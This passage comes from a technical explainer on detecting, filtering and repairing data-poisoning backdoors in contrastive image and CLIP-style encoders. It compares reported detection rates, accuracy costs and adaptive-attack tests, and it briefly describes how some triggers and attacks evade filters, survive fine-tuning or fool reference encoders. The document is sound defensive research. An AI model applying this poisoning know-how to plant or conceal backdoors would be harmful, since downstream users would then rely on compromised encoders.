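An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. Suppose the sample contains five triggered images and $k$ is 16. The 16 neighbours of a triggered image are then the other four triggered images and 12 clean ones. If $r_k$ is 0.9 for triggered images and 0.5 for clean ones, the average in the denominator is 0.6 and the triggered image scores 1.5.

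In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, the density detector found 91.7 percent of the images with Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, but only 48 to 52 percent against three image-only poisoning attacks. The failed detectors' scores suggest that half of the test images carried a trigger, so the lower rates are no better than guessing. Entanglement would explain the difference, because triggered images that mix with genuine members of the target class do not lie in a sparse region.

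A filter that finds 91.7 percent of the poison would leave about 25 of 300 planted pairs. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments on three million pairs, 75 planted pairs gave a much weaker backdoor than 300, so 25 might do no harm. Other attacks need less poison to work. ToxicTextCLIP, for example, usually still worked after the pairs that TraceGuard detected were removed.

Filtering also removes clean data. In the test with 1 percent poison, the filters could remove up to 10 percent of the dataset. If a filter removed that much, at least nine of every ten examples it discarded would be clean. Within that limit, the density detector and DEFUSE both cut the success rate of the image–text backdoor to 10 percent or less. Almost every other combination of filter and attack failed.

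The density detector found triggers in public data, the unintentional backdoors mentioned earlier. A defender may therefore want to remove a flagged group even if nobody planted it, but its presence does not prove an attack.

### Changing how the encoder trains

Composite-image attacks rely on two crops of one picture showing different things. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with localized cropping, which takes one random crop, enlarges that region by a fifth, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. If the enlargement adds a tenth of the width on each side, a second crop of the same width overlaps the first by at least 90 percent, so one crop cannot show only a dog while the other shows only a cat.

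Localized cropping reduced CorruptEncoder's success rate from 89.9 to 0.9 percent and clean accuracy from 61.2 to 56.3 percent. An unpoisoned encoder lost about as much accuracy, so the cropping itself causes the loss. Two crops from nearly the same place share colours and textures, which probably lets the encoder match them without learning much about the object. Removing random cropping altogether, as in the tests described earlier, reduces accuracy far more. Zhang and colleagues also tried an existing method that centres the crops on the main object. Accuracy rose slightly, to 62.1 percent, but the attack still succeeded 90.8 percent of the time because the selected region included both the object and the trigger.

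Localized cropping should not help against CTRL or BLTO, because their triggers cover the whole image and so appear in both crops along with the class content. It also cannot defend against false captions.

Liu and colleagues found that stopping pre-training early made their targeted attack less successful but also lowered accuracy. They also tried bagging, which trains many encoders on random subsets of the data, builds a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. With 100 subsets of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the attack never succeeded, but the accuracy of the STL10 classifier fell to 43.1 percent, a relative loss of 39 percent.

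Bagging has a mathematical guarantee that holds when few enough subsets contain poison, but that guarantee cannot explain this result. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, a subset of 500 images contains five poisoned ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7 percent. The encoders probably trained on too little data to learn the association. Voting would be better suited to attacks that use very few poisoned examples. If a trainer splits three million pairs into ten separate parts and trains an encoder on each, three planted pairs can affect at most three of the ten encoders. The other seven could outvote them if they agree, although each encoder would be weaker than one trained on all the data.

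*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) summarises two methods that keep suspect images and captions apart during CLIP-style training. RoCLIP draws a random pool of captions and matches each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. If a cat photograph has a planted caption about dogs, RoCLIP will usually pair it with a caption about cats, as long as the encoder still recognises the cat. SafeCLIP first trains the image and text encoders separately, so that no false pair can connect them, and then sorts the pairs into safe and risky ones.

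RoCLIP's protection can reduce a model's accuracy. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) lists RoCLIP's results for a model trained on one million pairs, 150 of them poisoned. The attack success rate fell from 78 percent to zero, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 9.60 to 6.63 percent, a relative drop of almost a third. The pool rarely contains a caption as precise as the image's own, which may account for much of the loss.

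Both methods depend on poisoned captions fitting their images badly. Some attacks described earlier use captions that fit so well that checking similarity scores misses most of the poisoned pairs. SafeCLIP would probably classify many of these as safe, and there is less reason for RoCLIP to replace a caption that already fits its image.

### Why clean fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place

Someone who has a poisoned encoder can continue training it on clean data, which takes much less computation than training a new one. Liu and colleagues did this for 300 epochs and made their attack less successful without losing accuracy, but they needed a large set of clean images.

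Fine-tuning on clean data works indirectly because none of the examples contains the trigger. Suppose the encoder's last layer computes

$$f(x)=\sum_j h_j(x)\,w_j$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activity of neuron $j$ and the vector $w_j$ is what that neuron adds to the embedding. Write $g$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding. The derivative with respect to $w_j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_j}=h_j(x)\,g$$

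If neuron $j$ responds only to the trigger, $h_j(x)$ is zero for every clean image, so fine-tuning on clean data never changes $w_j$. The neuron will still push a triggered image towards the target class after any number of epochs, unless the optimiser also shrinks unused weights. Real encoders spread the response to a trigger over many neurons that clean images also use, so fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor. But no clean example requires the encoder to remove the backdoor completely. The gradients are also small, because the encoder already matches most clean pairs well.

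In a related result, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* that lightly fine-tuning a backdoored supervised network moved its weights but kept them in the region where the backdoor works. They trained a curve of intermediate networks between the original network and the fine-tuned copy. The loss on poisoned images stayed low along the whole curve, so the backdoor worked throughout.

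An attacker can also prepare for this repair: *BadCLIP++* reports a backdoor built to survive clean fine-tuning.

### Stronger repairs

CleanCLIP adds a separate fine-tuning task for each encoder. The image encoder matches altered versions of the same picture, and the text encoder matches reworded versions of the same caption. These tasks do not use the pairing between images and captions, so they weaken the link between the trigger and captions about the target class.

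EftCLIP, by Hossain and colleagues, tries to choose the fine-tuning data more carefully. The suspect CLIP model lists the objects it recognises in a picture, and a segmentation model then tries to locate them. If CLIP lists an umbrella that the segmentation model cannot find, the picture may contain a trigger. EftCLIP then selects more clean pairs from the classes this check marks as affected. The check detected 87 to 90 percent of triggered images, but those images carried the same trigger as the training data. A defender without any triggered images could not use it to identify the affected classes.

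Distillation trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate the suspect one on clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the student has little opportunity to learn the old encoder's response to it.

Peng and colleagues use a symmetry of neural networks. If two neurons in a layer swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network computes exactly the same function. Their method reorders the neurons of a copy so that they match the original's as badly as possible. The copy still has the backdoor, but its weights lie in a different region. The method then trains a curve between the two on clean data:

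$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_M+t^2\,\theta_B$$

Here $\theta_A$ is the weights of the original, $\theta_B$ is the weights of the reordered copy, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Training changes only $\theta_M$. For contrastive encoders, the method uses the network at $t=0.25$, whose weights are a mix of 56 percent $\theta_A$, 38 percent $\theta_M$ and 6 percent $\theta_B$.

To see why this can help, suppose one neuron detects fur and another detects the trigger, and the copy has them in the opposite order. Mixing the two networks blends the fur and trigger detectors in both positions, which damages both. Clean training then adjusts $\theta_M$ to restore the response to fur, but clean images provide no training signal to restore the response to the trigger. A second stage puts the neurons back in their original order and trains another curve to recover more of the lost accuracy.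 The method repeats the procedure once.

The table shows attack success and clean accuracy in percent, before and after each repair. The distillation results are from Zhang and colleagues.

| Repair | Encoder and test | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | OpenAI's CLIP, ImageNet | 94.6 → 17.0 | 58.4 → 57.0 |
| EftCLIP | OpenAI's CLIP, ImageNet | 94.6 → 13.9 | 58.4 → 58.2 |
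| CleanCLIP | CLIP trained on 3 million pairs, ImageNet | 99.9 → 10.6 | 19.0 → 18.1 |
| EftCLIP | CLIP trained on 3 million pairs, ImageNet | 99.9 → 9.7 | 19.0 → 19.4 |
| Distillation, 5% clean data | MoCo v2, 100 ImageNet classes | 89.9 → 1.1 | 61.2 → 49.4 |
| Distillation, 20% clean data | MoCo v2, 100 ImageNet classes | 89.9 → 1.0 | 61.2 → 58.7 |
| Weight symmetry | SimCLR, STL10 | 99.7 → 4.4 | 76.7 → 71.1 |
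| Weight symmetry | CLIP, zero-shot on Food101 | 100.0 → 0.3 | 67.7 → 61.7 |

The methods were tested against different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank them. The two fine-tuning methods preserved accuracy best but left more of the backdoor intact than the others. After CleanCLIP was applied to OpenAI's model, the trigger still worked on about one image in six.

Fine-tuning takes little compute. Hossain and colleagues trained their own CLIP on three million pairs for 64 epochs and repaired it with 100,000 pairs for 10 epochs, so the repair processed about half a percent as many examples as the original training. They used 250,000 pairs to repair OpenAI's model.

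Distillation loses accuracy because there is too little clean data. Students distilled from an unpoisoned encoder did no better, reaching 49.5 percent with about 6,500 images and 58.2 percent with about 26,000.

Peng and colleagues tested the weight-symmetry repair using 5 percent of the clean training data for SimCLR encoders and about 120,000 captioned images for CLIP. Across twelve tests, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 7.9 points to a gain of 3.9. An older repair, which connects the encoder by a curve to a fine-tuned copy instead of a reordered one, left the CLIP backdoor working at least 96.6 percent of the time. But it reduced the attack success rate to below 10 percent in four of six SimCLR tests, so reordering is not always necessary.

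Peng and colleagues' proof supports the method less strongly than these results do. They prove that an upper bound on the loss along the curve is higher when the neurons match badly, which allows the loss on poisoned images to rise but does not guarantee that it will. The main encoder tests used BadEncoder, in which the attacker controls training, so they do not show directly how well the repair works against planted data.

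### Screening inputs while the encoder is in use

Some defenders cannot change the encoder, such as those who use it through a paid service. They can still screen images by comparing each embedding with other evidence about the same image. Screening leaves the backdoor in place but is meant to stop triggered images from taking effect.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that large encoders trained independently tend to represent the same images as similar. Its method embeds each input with the suspect encoder and with trusted reference encoders, by default DINOv2 and SigLIP2's image encoder. A small network learns from clean images to tell whether a set of embeddings comes from a single image, using embeddings from different images as negative examples. If a trigger makes the suspect encoder embed a ship as a banana while the reference encoders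 still place it near other ships, the embeddings do not fit together. A second version of the network uses the reference embeddings to replace the suspect one with an embedding that fits.

Across seven attacks on image-only encoders, this correction reduced average attack success from 99.18 to 3.43 percent. Average accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60 to 66.49 percent, compared with 77.47 percent on clean images. For two attacks on CLIP, attack success fell to zero, and accuracy was 54.80 percent on triggered images and 64.03 percent on clean ones.

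Chen and colleagues also give a bound on the detector's errors. Let $\gamma$ be the difference between the average scores of mismatched and matched embeddings, and let $\kappa$ limit how much the scores vary. With a threshold midway between the averages, each error rate is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\Big)$$

For scores confined to an interval of length $L$, the theorem uses $\kappa^2=L^2/4$. Since $\gamma$ cannot exceed $L$, the exponent is never below $-1/2$ and the bound is never below about 61 percent. The bound is useful only if the scores vary much less than this limit allows. The theorem also assumes that mismatches come from randomly chosen pictures, whereas an attacker chooses where a triggered image lands. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

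DEFUSE fine-tunes a public image generator to create images from the suspect encoder's embeddings, then uses DINOv2 to compare each generated image with the original input. A clean photograph of a ship should produce an image of some kind of ship. If a trigger has moved the photograph's embedding to "banana", the generated image shows a banana or nothing recognisable. DEFUSE uses DINOv2 instead of comparing pixels directly because a global embedding keeps too little detail to reproduce the original pixels.

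The following table gives the results, in percent, for the four data-poisoning attacks. The false-alarm rates can be calculated from the other two columns if half of the test images were triggered.

| Attack | Triggered images found | Flagged images that were triggered | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on target-class images | 85.2 | 81.0 | 20 |
| CTRL | 75.5 | 77.0 | 23 |
| BLTO | 86.8 | 81.4 | 20 |
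| Carlini and Terzis's backdoor | 98.0 | 92.3 | 8 |

Even 8 percent is a high rate for everyday screening. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger, only about 1 percent of flagged inputs will contain one. Each check also runs an image generator for about 20 steps, which takes far more computation than computing the embedding.

The image generator also needs training images. Chen and colleagues used clean pictures from 900 ImageNet classes. Detection changed little when they mixed in up to 30,000 poisoned images, about 3.3 percent of the set, so the data do not have to be perfectly clean. Pictures from an unrelated field might work less well.

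The region-level method of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, CLIPGuard, looks for the part of the picture that causes the shift. It covers one grid cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. A segmentation model outlines objects in the most sensitive cells, and an inpainting model fills in each candidate. For each filled-in region $s$, the method computes

$$\mathrm{score}(s)=\alpha\,\|f(\hat x_s)-f(x)\|+\beta\,\Delta_s$$

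where $\hat x_s$ is the picture with the region replaced, $\Delta_s$ is the drop in similarity to the texts that matched the original best, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A high score means that the region was responsible for the prediction, and the encoder then receives the filled-in picture instead.

This score could lead the method to erase genuine objects, because the only dog in a photograph is also responsible for the prediction "dog". Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report attack success as low as 1.05 percent and clean accuracy as high as 86.34 percent in tests where 10 percent of the fine-tuning images were poisoned. The approach suits small triggers better than faint textures spread across the whole picture, since covering one cell removes little of such a texture.

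The three methods make different assumptions:

| Method | What the defender needs | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| Platonic Defense | Trusted encoders that cover the same kind of image, and clean images | Attack success 3.4% on average for image-only encoders, 0% for CLIP |
| DEFUSE | A public image generator, one trusted encoder, and mostly clean images | Misses 2–25% of triggered images, flags 8–23% of clean ones |
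| CLIPGuard | Segmentation and inpainting models, and the ability to query the encoder many times per image | Attack success 1.05% at best |

A defender with a trusted encoder should first ask why the suspect one is still needed. It could be needed because a larger system, such as a language model that accepts images, was trained to use its embeddings, or because it specialises in something like chest X-rays. In the second case, general encoders may be poor references because they may represent even clean images differently.

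The same research group developed the Noisy Alignment attack and two defences, DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense. Its members know the attacks well, but other teams have not yet repeated the experiments, so the error rates for both defences come only from this group's set-up.

### What would show that a repair worked

A defense must lower the attack success rate, but a low rate alone doesn't show that the model classifies triggered images correctly. DEFUSE can also redraw an input before the encoder sees it, which reduced the success rate of BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP, from 88.9 percent to zero. Accuracy on the same triggered images rose only from 0 to 28.4 percent, so the model still misclassified most of them, though not as the target class. A defender should therefore report accuracy on triggered images alongside the attack success rate and compare both with a clean encoder's results.

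Peng and colleagues count a repair as successful when the attack works less than 15 percent of the time, so a successful repair can still leave an attack that works on one image in seven. A better criterion is that the repaired encoder responds to the trigger no more than clean encoders do. The test should include stronger versions of the trigger and every kind of classifier that people will build on the encoder. It should also include the checks by class and group, because a repair can damage a small class without changing average accuracy much.

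A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure any of this on the suspect encoder. They can poison a clean encoder of the same design in a closed environment, apply the repair and measure what remains. The trial should include weak backdoors from planted data, since a repair tested only on attacks with 99 percent success may not remove them. If the repair works on all ten encoders in a trial, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Testing thousands of images on one encoder does not reduce that uncertainty.

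A repair may also suppress a backdoor without removing it. One check is to fine-tune the repaired encoder on clean data and test whether the backdoor returns. Another is to train both the repaired encoder and a clean one on a few poisoned examples. If the repaired encoder learns the backdoor much faster, part of the association probably remained after the repair.

In the most demanding tests, the attacker knows the defence. The clustering filter that Liu and colleagues tried, described earlier, failed such a test. Peng and colleagues tested the weight-symmetry repair by training attacks to keep the backdoor working along the repair curve, and report that the repair still removed the backdoor.

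Chen and colleagues tested the Platonic Defense with four reference encoders and an attacker who could fool some or all of them. With all four intact, the attack never succeeded and accuracy was 62.5 percent. Fooling one reference usually made little difference, but fooling SigLIP2 alone raised attack success to 25.7 percent and lowered accuracy to about 32 percent. With two references fooled, attack success ranged from zero to 78.2 percent depending on the pair, and with all four fooled it was 100 percent. The defense therefore depends on references that do not share a weakness, which adding more encoders of the same kind may not provide.

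In the test of DEFUSE, the attacker altered triggered images to make the drawing match the input. This lowered the detector's score to 0.78. The score is the chance that the detector rates a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. The defender raised it back to 0.90 by adding random noise to the inputs, but the attacker had not prepared for the noise. A fair follow-up would let the attack adapt to that too.

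### Two worked choices

Suppose a company has trained a CLIP-style model on three million captioned web images and found a backdoor trigger that works on it. The company has the data, the weights and enough computing power to train the model again. Training at this size took Carlini and Terzis about 100 GPU-hours.

The company should filter the data and retrain the model. It can first remove every pair that contains the known trigger, then look for other poisoned pairs with the density detector and an image–text similarity score. If it lets the filters remove 10 percent of the data, it loses at most 300,000 pairs. That would probably harm the model less than RoCLIP, which reduced accuracy by almost a third in the one-million-pair test. If the retrained model still responds to the trigger, the filters have missed too much, and RoCLIP becomes more attractive. CleanCLIP can reduce the risk while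 the new model trains, but it should not be the final repair because one image in six was still vulnerable in one test.

If the company had trained on images without captions, the density detector would probably not help. It could use PatchSearch against a patch if it had the clean images that method needs. It could use localized cropping against composites, though this would lower accuracy by about five points. Neither method is likely to work against a texture that covers whole pictures, and in that case the company would do better to drop the suspect source.

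A hypothetical small firm sorts food photographs with a downloaded CLIP encoder. It has the weights and 120,000 clean captioned images but none of the original training data. In testing, the firm has found a patch that, when added to photographs, causes most of them to be assigned to one class.

The simplest solution is to replace the encoder with one from a trusted source and fit a new classifier. This removes the backdoor and costs little. If other software depends on the old embeddings, the firm can try the weight-symmetry repair. In tests on Food101, the repair reduced attack success against a linear probe from 97.9 to 1.0 percent and accuracy from 72.6 to 69.3 percent. The zero-shot classifier lost six points of accuracy, which is a reason to use a probe. The repair also changes the embeddings, so the firm would have to check that the other software still works.

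If the firm could reach the encoder only through a paid service, it would have to screen inputs. Suppose it handles 10,000 photographs a day and ten carry the trigger. At DEFUSE's error rates for Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, the screen would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 820 clean photographs. Rejecting every flagged photograph would annoy customers, and checking them by hand would take hours. The firm could instead send them to a classifier built on a trusted encoder, so a false alarm would require only a second prediction.
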